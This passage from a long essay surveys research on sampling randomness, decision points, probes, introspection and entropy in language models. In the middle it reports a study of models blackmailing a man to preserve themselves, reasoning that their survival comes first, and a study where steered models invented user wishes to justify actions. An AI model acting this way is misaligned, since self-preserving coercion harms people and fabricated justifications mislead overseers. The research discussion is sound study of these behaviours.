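In a physics question, the model wrote out an equation whose solution was 8.9, the correct answer. For the first digit of its answer, however, it gave "9" a probability of 54 per cent and "8" only 29 per cent, and it answered 9.8. Greedy decoding picks the 9 every time. Sampling at temperature 1 would have picked the 8 about three times in ten, but the equation would have played no part in determining which runs those were.

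Small chances of a switch also add up over a long answer. If each of 200 tokens has a 1 per cent chance of changing the answer, only 13 per cent of runs ($0.99^{200}$) avoid every switch. Bigelow and colleagues estimated that the average chance of completing an answer without a large switch was 13 to 33 per cent, depending on the task.

Thirty reruns leave a good deal of noise, however. For an answer with a true share of $o$, the typical error after $S$ reruns is

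$$\sqrt{\frac{o(1-o)}{S}}$$

which is about 9 percentage points when $o$ is one half and $S$ is 30, but less than 2 points when $S$ is 1,000. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, used up to 1,000 reruns at each position, and most of the apparent jumps disappeared. The odds of each answer stayed level or drifted slowly, apart from a few points at which they changed abruptly, sometimes after a single token. At those points the network's scores leave the answer open and the random number settles it. They tested only two small models on multiple-choice questions, so forks may be more or less common in longer work.

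### What share of the tokens matters

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) gives the name "forking tokens" to the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. The cut-off for the top fifth was 0.672. The refund agent's four options at temperature 1 have an entropy of about 1.05, so its decision would fall in the top fifth. Many draws that don't affect the answer would too, because the probability can be spread over several ways of phrasing the same answer.

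*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) illustrates this with a long geometry solution by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think that reaches the correct answer, 588. The researchers had the model continue 16 times from each line break to estimate its chance of reaching that answer. In roughly the first quarter of the text, the model repeatedly set up a calculation, got it wrong and corrected it, and the chance swung between 0.62 and 1. The researchers identified ten places as forks using entropy, but six of them came later, when every continuation reached 588 and the model was only choosing between interchangeable phrases.

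The share of tokens that affect the outcome is therefore probably much lower than a fifth. In six of the seven tasks given to GPT-3.5, most answers had no detectable fork. According to *Thought Anchors* (2025), sentences in which a model plans or deals with its uncertainty influence the final answer more than those in which it calculates or recalls a fact.

A sentence can also look decisive when the model would soon have produced the same thought anyway. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a fictional scenario in which a model can protect itself by threatening to expose a man's affair. The researchers took reasoning by four models that had ended in blackmail and generated 100 new continuations from each sentence. If the content of a removed sentence came back later, they removed it again. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical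 considerations" did not return after one to four removals, and the models blackmailed about as often without them. Plans for the threatening e-mail were harder to remove and had a larger effect on how often the models blackmailed.

If a plan keeps recurring under new random numbers, it reflects a tendency of the network, regardless of which draw first produced it. This gives some support to the view that these systems act on something more stable than the draw. The models' text makes concern for survival look like their main reason, but that concern had hardly any effect on what they did. So if a model does act for reasons, its text alone doesn't establish what they are.

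### When the answer stops changing

A model may give the right answer if stopped halfway but change its answer later if it continues. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an answer as settled only if the model would also give it at every later point that the researchers check.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately. They left out problems that the model could solve without reasoning. On most of the remaining problems, its confidence rose in one big step. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. That model settled on its answer after 43 to 68 per cent of its reasoning, depending on the type of problem, whereas Google's gemma-4-26B often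 did so after only 13 to 23 per cent.

Both then carried on reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b often hedged or checked its work. To test whether this later text mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in it. With a fifth of the later numbers wrong, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer 95 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent when the wrong numbers came before the decisive step. With half of them wrong, the figures were 72 and 27 per cent. Scalena and colleagues call the later reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the answer. That seems too strong, because wrong numbers in it can change more than a quarter of the answers. A check that confirms an answer leaves it unchanged, but could have changed it by producing a different result.

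gpt-oss-20b often reached a confident guess and then dropped it before settling on an answer. When Scalena and colleagues sampled several lines of reasoning for the same mathematics problem, the runs produced mostly the same wrong guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Each run had its own random draws, so the shared guesses must come largely from the problem and the network. These dropped guesses are about as close as the experiments get to showing a model weighing alternatives. Keshet would reply that a model can produce competing answers and drop some of them without understanding that they compete.

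When an answer is settled also depends on the question's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small programs called probes to predict the final answers of two large models from their activations, the numbers inside each network. On fairly easy exam questions, the probes could predict the answer almost from the start, long before another model could tell from reading the text. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable from its activations at about the same rate as from its text. The contrast between the easier and harder questions was weaker for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. In *Why2Speak* (2026), where a model could act or abstain, the decision formed only late in the reasoning.

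The refund agent's last draw may therefore decide the case in some runs. In others, an earlier draw between "photo" and "complaint" may have already decided it.

### Reading a decision before the model writes it

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey's team found that the model already represented "rabbit" before it began the second line. When they suppressed that representation, the line ended in "habit" instead, and when they put in "green", it ended in "green", which didn't rhyme. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues developed simpler tests and applied them to many models. They too could change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, by altering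 a model's internal state beforehand.

The sampler still had to draw every word of Claude's line, and an unlucky draw could have spoiled the rhyme. But the probabilities for "like", "a" and "starving" already depended on the ending the network favoured. In this case the preference, if we can call it that, existed before the sampler reached the ending, so the draw didn't introduce it.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) looks for early decisions in a task closer to the refund agent's, where a model must decide whether to call a tool. The researchers trained probes on the activations of two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, taken just before the first word of reasoning. When given one case in which the model went on to call a tool and one in which it didn't, the probes correctly identified which was which more than 90 per cent of the time in all four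 tests.

They then added or subtracted a vector that pointed from the activations in cases without a tool call towards those in cases with one. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of the decisions, depending on the model, the test and whether the vector was added or subtracted. An unrelated vector of similar size reversed none. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. With the vector added, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

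Neither result quite proves that the model decides first and reasons afterwards. The probe may have detected something about the request, such as the lack of a suitable tool, that would lead to the decision once the model considered it. Although Esakkiraja and colleagues derived the vector from the model's state before any reasoning, they kept adding it while the model reasoned, so it could have changed a decision the model was still making.

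Probes can also mislead by picking up an option that the model is about to mention but hasn't chosen. Just before a model names an option, its activations must contain what it needs to produce that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the next option a model would mention and for its final answer. They tested both on Qwen3.5-4B just before it mentioned a wrong option. The next-mention probe was right 97 per cent of the time, while the final-answer probe was right 22 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. So if the refund agent is about to write "I could refuse, but", a probe might find "refuse" in its activations even though the agent hasn't decided to refuse.

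Han and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on and a different set of questions, where the final answer was much easier to read from the activations than the next mention. Because they changed the model, the task and the probe together, they can't say what made the difference. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) avoids part of the problem by reading yes-or-no answers before the reasoning starts, and by shuffling which answer is labelled A or B so that a preference for one letter isn't mistaken for a decision. But in general, finding an answer in a network's activations is weaker evidence of a decision than changing the activations and seeing the answer change.

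### Sampling that hardly varies

We can find some evidence that a model has finished evaluating before the draw without access to its activations. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* reports that language models sometimes decide almost deterministically even at a non-zero temperature. Suppose we tell a model that a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10 and ask for the probability of heads. It might say 0.7 nearly every time. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed tosses most probable. The sampler still draws a random number for every token, but nearly every number leads to the same reply, so for the question of choice this case hardly differs from greedy decoding.

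A model answers deterministically when one option's score is far enough ahead of the others. This matters to psychologists who apply to models a method borrowed from experiments on people. In that method, they feed each answer into the next question and treat the resulting chain as random samples of what the person expects. If a model answers deterministically, the method can produce a "false prior", a set of expectations that the model does not have.

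### How a model treats words it did not plan

A model continues from whatever token the sampler has drawn, and Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues compare an unlucky draw with a slip of the tongue. Someone who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel, but says "hole", is unlikely to change the story to fit, whereas a language model might. One interpretation they suggest is that people usually have some intention before they speak, while language models "truly decide what to say next on the fly". GPT-3.5 behaved consistently with this interpretation when it named the wrong actress, Mia Sara, and then placed her in a film she did not appear in.

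The rhyming experiments count against the most general version of that claim, because Claude had an ending prepared. Models can also overturn the results of earlier draws, as gpt-oss-20b did when it dropped its guesses. So a model may defend or discard a chance result, and we can't tell from a defence alone whether it would have defended whatever result it got.

Esakkiraja and colleagues found that models often defend a decision that someone else has forced on them. In one test, the added vector made Qwen3-4B call a tool, and two other models classified how its reasoning had changed. In 53 of the 58 replies on which they agreed, Qwen3-4B had invented facts or user wishes to justify the call. This is a poor kind of endorsement, because a shop assistant who could be made to defend any decision, by a method she didn't notice, would not be showing her own judgement.

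Models respond more selectively to text that someone inserts into their reasoning. Macar and colleagues wrote sentences by hand that expressed doubts about blackmail or raised alternatives, but inserting them into the models' reasoning had little effect on whether the models went ahead. They then had the model generate candidate sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some kinds of sentence stopped the blackmail completely. A doubt seems to affect the model more when the model might have written it itself, and the simplest explanation is that the model's own sentences fit better with what came before.

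### Asking a model whether it meant what it said

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025) includes a more direct test. The researchers showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the answer themselves with a random word such as "bread". They then asked the models whether they had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically replied that it was an accident.

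A model could reach this verdict from the conversation alone, since bread had nothing to do with the sentence. To find out whether it also used its earlier internal state, the researchers changed that state. They added a vector representing bread to the activations for the sentence, which come before the inserted answer. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted "bread" as what it had meant to say and made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. It partly retracted this explanation as too bizarre. With another word, the explanation was more plausible and the model did not retract it.

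The researchers repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and compared adding the matching word's vector with adding another word's vector or none. Opus 4.1 disowned fewer of the inserted words with the matching vector than in either comparison. Adding that vector only afterwards, while asking whether the model had meant the word, did not have a similar effect. This suggests that the model's reply depends on what it computed before the answer, and not just on whether the word is prominent in its activations when it replies.

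The effect depended on adding the vector slightly more than halfway through the network. It was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker or absent in the other Claude models. All of these models are now old, and the researchers used only one or a few wordings of each question.

In another experiment, the researchers told the model that they might put a thought into its network, and asked whether it detected one. At the most effective depth and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the thought and named it correctly in about 20 per cent of trials. When the researchers added nothing, the standard Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials. Models without post-training reported a thought fairly often, but no more often when the researchers had added one. When the researchers asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies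 suggested that it had detected the thought.

Tests with whole texts have given mixed results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites two studies. In one, by Panickssery and colleagues, models could to some extent tell their own writing from that of people and other models. In the other, by Davidson and colleagues, models just picked the answer they considered best, whoever had written it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, investigates whether leading models can tell when someone has inserted or edited their earlier replies. This matters in practice because many safety tests rely on such edits and may be less valid if the model notices them.

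### Disowning a word without owning the rest

Keshet holds that a model has no unified perspective from which it could endorse or disavow an output, and that the computation behind each output involves no self-reference. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the bread experiment. Opus 4.1's reply depended on comparing a word in its answer with its own earlier activations, and changing those activations changed the reply, so the network does refer to itself in at least a weak sense.

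Keshet's first claim holds up better. A bank's fraud system also separates payments a customer probably meant to make from those she probably didn't, by comparing each one with her usual spending, but questioning an unusual payment doesn't mean the system has taken responsibility for the others. The Anthropic researchers themselves suspect that the model relies on a fairly simple mechanism that measures how likely a word was, given what the network had computed before. This would be useful after post-training, because people often insert words into a model's reply to get around its safeguards. The researchers also found that checking a word worked best at one depth in the network and reporting an inserted thought at another, which they take as a sign of several narrow mechanisms. We would not expect this from a single point of view.

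If Anthropic's guess about the mechanism is right, the model should treat an unlikely draw much like an inserted word. The refund agent rarely refuses a customer with a damaged parcel. If asked about one of those refusals, it might well call it an accident, although nobody had tampered with the reply. It might equally accept "refund" as its own word when an employee had typed it in. This is a prediction, because Anthropic's experiment used inserted words, not unlucky draws. If it holds, the model sorts its words by how well they fit the network's own tendencies, not by whether the sampler produced them. Hobart similarly argued that an act is a man's own only if it comes from his character.

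Once someone has altered its activations, the model accepts "bread" as its own word even though it never produced it, so its saying "I meant that" is poor evidence that it meant the word. But this doesn't necessarily show that the model has no standpoint. A person with a false memory of making a promise might apologise for breaking it, and we would still say that she has a standpoint and that somebody has misled her.

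To distinguish a person in that position from a fraud system, we would look at what she does after disowning an action. A person who says she didn't mean to refuse a refund will normally try to put it right, and will be annoyed with herself if she does it again. In the bread experiment, the model only had to say whether it had meant a word, and nothing depended on its answer. A more demanding test would have the refund agent refuse a customer because of an unlikely draw, give it a way to reverse the refusal, and see whether it did so without being asked if it had made a mistake.

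## Experiments on whether models can control their own randomness

If the refund agent noticed and reversed its unlikely refusals, it would be removing randomness that served no purpose. In some other jobs, an agent has good reason to act at random, so researchers can test whether it produces the randomness the job needs.

### Guarding four servers

Suppose a security agent can inspect only one of four servers at a time. An attacker has watched for long enough to know how often the agent inspects each server, and then attacks one of them. The attack fails if the agent is inspecting that server and succeeds otherwise. If the agent inspects server $i$ with probability $p_i$, the attacker does best to go for the least protected server, and succeeds with probability

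$$1 - \min_i p_i$$

The four inspection probabilities sum to 1, so at least one is 25 per cent or less, and an attacker who targets that server succeeds at least 75 per cent of the time. The agent can limit the attacker to exactly 75 per cent by inspecting every server equally often in an unpredictable order. This is the minimax solution, the policy that minimises the worst-case loss. If the agent inspected one server only 10 per cent of the time, 90 per cent of attacks on that server would succeed.

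In the refund example, a draw of 0.60 produced a step other than the highest-scoring one. The guard has no reason to inspect server B rather than server C on a given occasion, but it has good reason to inspect each of them a quarter of the time. A random draw would therefore carry out the guard's policy without overriding anything. Like the flatmates who toss a coin to decide who washes up, the guard could choose the lottery without choosing the result. The draw doesn't have to be undetermined, since a seeded generator works just as well if the attacker can't find out the seed.

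Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, gave this job to three of Google's Gemini models. The prompt included the correct policy, which was to select each server with equal probability. The researchers ran it 1,024 times for each model, each in a new conversation. An attacker who knew the resulting frequencies would have succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 per cent of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. By the formula above, Gemini 3 Flash inspected the server it chose least often about 35 times, and the other two models inspected theirs once, compared with 256 times under an even split.

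### Stating the odds and missing them

Gu and colleagues also gave models a more basic test, asking for a random digit, a random number between 0 and 1, and a random value from a bell curve. For each of the four models in their main comparison, the chance that a correct sampler would stray as far from the target as the model did was at most about 2 in 10⁴². The models favoured particular numbers, such as 7 and 42. Given the options "left, right, up, down, fire", they favoured "up", but when the researchers listed "up" and "down" first, they favoured "left" and "right".

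The models' written reasoning shows that they understood the request. In one summary, Gemini 2.5 Flash noted that every digit should have a one in ten chance, picked 7, and added that "the choice is random enough for this operation". Gemini 2.5 Pro described running an internal random number generator, reported that the generator had produced a 3, and answered 8. The network has no such generator, so the model was describing how someone might pick a digit rather than how it had picked one.

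In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found the same gap in GPT-4o. When they asked it to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A in all 200 conversations. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B. So the model used the probabilities to pick the likelier option, not to mix the two. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave the right proportions.

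Post-training seems to make this worse. Gu and colleagues turned off the written reasoning and read the probabilities that Qwen3-8B gave to the ten digits. It put 66 per cent on a single digit, while the base model, which had gone through only the first stage of training, gave no digit more than 14 per cent. Jang and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-2, through its whole training. They measured error by the total variation distance between the target probabilities $q$ and the observed frequencies $p$:

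$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

A model that always answers A when the target is 70 to 30 has an error of 0.30. OLMo-2's average error was 0.24 after the first stage of training, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Additional training alone does not explain the increase, because a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on computer code sampled about as well as the original. The base models were also poor samplers, though less so.

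Raising the temperature hardly helps. In some of the tests on GPT-4o, the top two options differed in score by more than 14. At a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI's interface allowed, a gap of 14 means the second option comes up about once in 1,100 draws. Jang and colleagues calculate that a 70 to 30 split would require a temperature near 17. But temperature affects every token in the reply, including the ones that hold a sentence together. When Gu and colleagues tried temperatures of up to 10, the models often failed to put a number in the answer box, and the numbers they did produce still failed the tests.

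### Random tokens and predictable actions

The decoder drew every token at random in all of these tests except a few at temperature zero. A guard that reasoned for several hundred tokens before naming a server therefore reached its answer through several hundred random draws, yet it still hardly ever inspected one particular server.

Gu and colleagues explain that a language model samples tokens, whereas a policy gives probabilities to actions, and tokens seldom correspond one to one with actions. For example, the actions "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token. In most other systems trained by reinforcement learning, the network gives probabilities to the actions and a program outside the network samples one. To send a quarter of its inspections to server B, a language model has to arrange its token probabilities so that the lines of reasoning it might write end in "B" a quarter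 of the time, which ordinary text prediction doesn't teach it to do.

The refund agent escalates the cases of about a third of customers with damaged parcels, although it has no policy of varying its action. The guard does have such a policy but mostly repeats the same action. Token-level sampling therefore doesn't show that a model is randomising on purpose, and it isn't enough to let the model do so.

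A model can split its answers evenly without randomising. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a game in which each player should choose each of two actions half the time. In one role, Gemma 4 chose each action in exactly half of 1,440 rounds because it always took whichever action the prompt listed first, and Foster had reversed the order in half the prompts.

Foster also gave the six models, which included Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a simpler task with no opponent. The prompt stated the probabilities, and the model only had to follow them. None did this reliably without a tool, and showing them their earlier choices did not solve the problem. Gu and colleagues had more success with this approach. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could see all its earlier digits, it chose each digit nearly equally often, although it tended to avoid recent ones, much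 as people do when they try to be random.

### Supplying the chance

Models do far better when the randomness comes from outside the model. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and asked it to use that number to pick one of seven colours. The model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, found that 0.639 fell in the fifth, and answered "purple". The decoder uses the same procedure, but here the model carried it out in writing, on options that mattered to the task. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the network) passed the tests for random digits this way, and those with at least 8 billion also passed the tests for the bell curve.

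When given a seed and the code for a random number generator, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the correct digit 94 per cent of the time without running the code. But when the researchers asked models to make up the seed first, the old bias returned because the models kept making up the same seeds. When models were allowed to run code, every conversation got the same "random" number, apparently because the program that ran the code started from the same seed each time. Telling the models to take a seed from the clock fixed this.

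Kou Misaki and Takuya Akiba of the Japanese company Sakana AI found a way for a model to randomize its answers without outside help. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), they tell the model to write a random string of characters and then use it to select an answer. The models usually settled on one of two methods. The simpler one adds up the characters' numerical codes, divides the sum by the number of options and takes the remainder. Suppose the guard has four options and writes "k7Qz". The codes are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 1. If A is 0 and B is 1, the guard inspects B.

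Each character may be biased, but adding them up dilutes the bias. Misaki and Akiba prove that with $M$ options, where $M$ is prime and the characters are independent, the error is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n} 2d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the distance of the $i$-th character from an even spread. With three options and characters that are each off by 0.2, ten characters bring the error below 0.0001. The characters in a real string are not independent, but a second theorem covers a more elaborate method that tolerates this.

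The technique cut DeepSeek-R1's error on a coin weighted 30 to 70 by 98 per cent, to about the level of an ordinary random number generator. Misaki and Akiba also had the model play rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to detect patterns. The programs could see every earlier move, while the model could see none. The model lost heavily when left to play as it liked and less heavily when told to play at random, but it broke even on average when using the technique. Since the technique is only an instruction, it also works on models whose temperature users can't change. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) counted 33 such models out of 205.

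Jang and colleagues had tried a similar method on GPT-4o, asking it to think of a random number and then apply a sampling algorithm to it. This reduced the average error only from 0.52 to 0.48. On the same model, the string technique reduced the error on the 30 to 70 coin by 92 per cent. The most likely reason for the difference is that a single number between 0 and 1 was nearly always close to 0.55, whereas a long string combines small amounts of randomness from many draws. When using the string technique, models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong, and a model that uses only the first character of its string keeps that character's bias.

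The string technique lets the model use the decoder's random draws. The draws vary the characters, which mean nothing by themselves, and the model's arithmetic then gives each server the share that the policy requires. The technique may not need the decoder's randomness, however. Misaki and Akiba also had a model write 100 strings in a row at temperature zero, and the strings became more complex as the model reasoned for longer. But at temperature zero a fresh conversation would normally start with the same string, so a guard that handled each request separately would keep going to the same server.

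### Models that set their own temperature

The temperature in the refund example came from outside, and it was the same for every customer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, moved this decision into the model. They added two small networks that read the vector $h$ from which the model computes its scores and, at each token, predict a temperature and a top-p value:

$$\hat{T}_t = f(h_t), \qquad \hat{P}_t = g(h_t, \hat{T}_t)$$

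Researchers normally can't train a network to set top-p, because a token is either in the set or out of it, and a small change in the setting usually leaves the set unchanged. Wang and colleagues replaced the sharp cut-off with a gradual one during training. They kept the original model fixed and trained only the two additions, using solutions to mathematics problems. With the additions, one small model averaged 37.4 per cent on four sets of competition problems, compared with 34.8 per cent for ordinary sampling and 30.6 per cent for greedy decoding.

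The predicted settings also responded to written requests. Before any targeted training, asking a model to be as certain as possible sometimes lowered the temperature it set. After some of this training, requests for low diversity lowered the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61, and requests for high diversity raised it to 0.82. But asking for no randomness lowered the temperature only modestly, when it should have dropped to nearly zero.

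In the refund agent, this would make the temperature depend on the complaint. If the damage was obvious and the additions set a temperature of 0.5, a draw of 0.60 would lead to a refund. If the complaint was ambiguous and they set it at 1, the same draw could lead to an escalation. The agent still wouldn't control the random number, but how much that number matters would be part of its response to the case, which answers one of the objections to counting the network and its sampler together as the chooser.

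In *Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (2026), a separate program observes an unchanged language model and adjusts its temperature and top-p, which makes it harder to say that the model regulates itself. The method in *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) is closer to self-regulation because it chooses the temperature based on the model's internal states. It trains this choice together with the choice of tokens and rewards both for success at the same task.

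### Whether a model can know its temperature

A person who controls how boldly she plays chess can usually tell whether she is playing boldly. An ordinary language model applies the temperature only after the network has computed its scores for the next token, so the network has no direct access to the setting. The temperature could be inferred only from the tokens already sampled.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that this trace can be enough. When they asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 for its temperature directly, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden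 in quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count a report as introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause it. They call this a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the answer through the sentence. They acknowledge that the model sometimes answers wrongly, but they did not measure how often.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply that anyone could have made the same inference. If a nurse takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly say that he has a fever, but he hasn't learned this by introspection. On their definition, a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with no more computation.

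Researchers tested four models from OpenAI and Google at temperatures from 0 to 2, asking them for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a computer game). Whatever the actual temperature, the models nearly always reported a high one after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. They were no better than chance at telling low temperatures from high ones, and no better than another model at judging their own sentences. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) draws the same conclusion, that the reports follow cues in the text that any reader could use.

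Song and colleagues have the stronger argument about these models, because a report that changes with the word "crazy" and hardly at all with the temperature is not even accurate. But a network could estimate its temperature better by keeping track of how unlikely its recent tokens had been, since text sampled at a high temperature contains more tokens to which the network gave low probabilities. A reader of the text doesn't have this information. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude's judgements about inserted words seemed to depend on a similar comparison between the text and the network's own predictions. If a model sets its own temperature, as in Wang and colleagues' design, the setting comes from the same internal vector as its words, so a report of the temperature could describe something inside the model.

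### Sampling during training

Keshet writes that sampling "is applied only at inference", meaning when a finished model answers questions. This is true of the first stage of training, in which the network predicts the next token of existing text, but not of reinforcement learning, where the model has to produce its own attempts before they can be rewarded.

In a widely used method called GRPO, which Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, describe, the model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task. A program gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ and compares it with the group's average:

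$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Training then makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose the refund agent, at temperature 1, makes five attempts at the damaged parcel and produces two refunds, two escalations and one refusal. If only refunds earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.4, so $A_i$ is +0.6 for each refund and −0.4 for each of the other attempts. With greedy decoding, all five attempts would be the same, every $A_i$ would be zero, and the agent would learn nothing.

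An early escalation that happened to earn a reward would therefore make later escalations more likely, even under greedy decoding. This undermines the idea that sampling is something engineers attach to a finished network, though it does not refute Keshet's main claim about authorship.

Rewarding successful attempts also tends to reduce the variation that learning depends on. As good attempts become more probable, the model tries fewer alternatives, and its entropy falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a training run for a search agent in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which time the agent had stopped exploring. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the tokens in better-than-average attempts are the main cause of entropy collapse, and weighting them differently in training can prevent it.

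Some loss of entropy is simply what success looks like. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to such training runs, where $R$ is performance, $H$ is entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Performance rises as entropy falls, but only up to $b - a$, where entropy is zero and the model can no longer explore alternatives. Developers therefore want to remove variation where it does harm and keep it where it might still lead to better results. The method in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), for instance, limits how much training can change the tokens most at risk of losing their remaining variation.

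Most of the useful learning happens at a minority of tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* trained models only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on all tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model did equally well and larger models did better. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls these high-entropy positions "decision points", and argues in its title that reinforcement learning selects among policies and does not teach new capabilities. When the token drawn at one of these positions affects the result and not just the phrasing, the probabilities there after training partly reflect what earlier draws at similar positions led to.

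### Rewarding variation itself

At best, ordinary rewards do not penalize variation. If one answer always earns the highest reward, a model does best by giving that answer every time. Jang and colleagues suspect that such rewards partly explain why post-trained models are such poor samplers.

Arabi and colleagues rewarded variation directly. The difficulty is that no single inspection of server B is right or wrong, because only the frequencies over many inspections can match the policy or miss it. And if the program gives a whole group of attempts one score for its frequencies, every attempt equals the average and $A_i$ is zero again. Their solution gives each attempt a reward that depends on how common its outcome was among the others:

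$$r_i = 2\big(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $q(x_i)$ is the target probability of the outcome, and $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share among the other attempts. Suppose the guard makes eight attempts and inspects A four times, B twice, and C and D once each. For each visit to A, three of the other seven attempts also went to A, so the reward is 2 × (0.25 − 0.43), or −0.36. The single visit to D receives a reward of +0.50. Training therefore makes the guard inspect A less often and the neglected servers more often.

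For a coin that should land heads 0.5 per cent of the time, a small Qwen model gave heads a probability of 67.8 per cent before this training and 4.1 per cent afterwards, which is still about eight times the target. The training took only one to three hours on a graphics processor, and the model also improved on kinds of distribution it had not practised.

A guard trained like this would vary its inspections because varying was rewarded in training, as in experiments where psychologists reward animals for unpredictable behaviour. This is a form of control that is absent when the variation comes from rounding errors on a chip. But the control belongs largely to the developers, who set the target of a quarter for each server. The weights also stop changing when training ends. If the guard then learned that the attacker could reach only server A, and it controlled its own variation, it would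 inspect A every time and start mixing again when the threat to the others returned. A guard that had only learned a habit would keep spreading its inspections as before.

Foster's game comes close to testing this, because the players have to work out the right mixture for themselves. One player earns more when their actions match, and the other earns more when they differ. In one version, the first player earns $80 if both take their first action, $20 if both take their second, and $10 if they differ. The $80 prize makes the first action tempting, but given the opponent's prizes, the first player should still take each action half the time. When the six models reasoned before answering, they took the first action in 95 to 99.7 per cent of rounds. An opponent who noticed this could always take the second action and limit them to little more than $10 a round. The right mixture would have earned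 them $18.75 a round on average against an opponent who also played correctly.

In an earlier experiment, 96 per cent of human participants also took the tempting action, so the models' failure hardly shows that they are unable to choose. It does show that producing a mixture of actions and deciding which mixture to use are separate abilities. When Foster gave the models an optional random number tool, they followed stated probabilities closely, but most could still be exploited in the game.

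## Studies of variable behaviour in animals and people, and of how observers judge it

Pigeons can learn to behave unpredictably or to repeat themselves, depending on which earns them food. In Foster's game, language models struggled to work out which mixture of actions to use, even when a tool helped them produce one. Psychologists have long studied animals' ability both to produce such mixtures and to work out which to use.

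### Pigeons that vary when it pays

In 1985 Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer gave pigeons two keys to peck. Each trial consisted of eight pecks, which allows 2⁸ = 256 different sequences of left and right. A bird got food only if its sequence differed from those in each of the previous five trials, and otherwise had to wait through a short timeout. The birds earned food on most trials, according to Neuringer and Jensen (2010), in *Operant Variability and Voluntary Action*. Page and Neuringer then raised the requirement in stages, until a sequence had to differ from the previous 50. A bird that pecked at random would pass that test with probability

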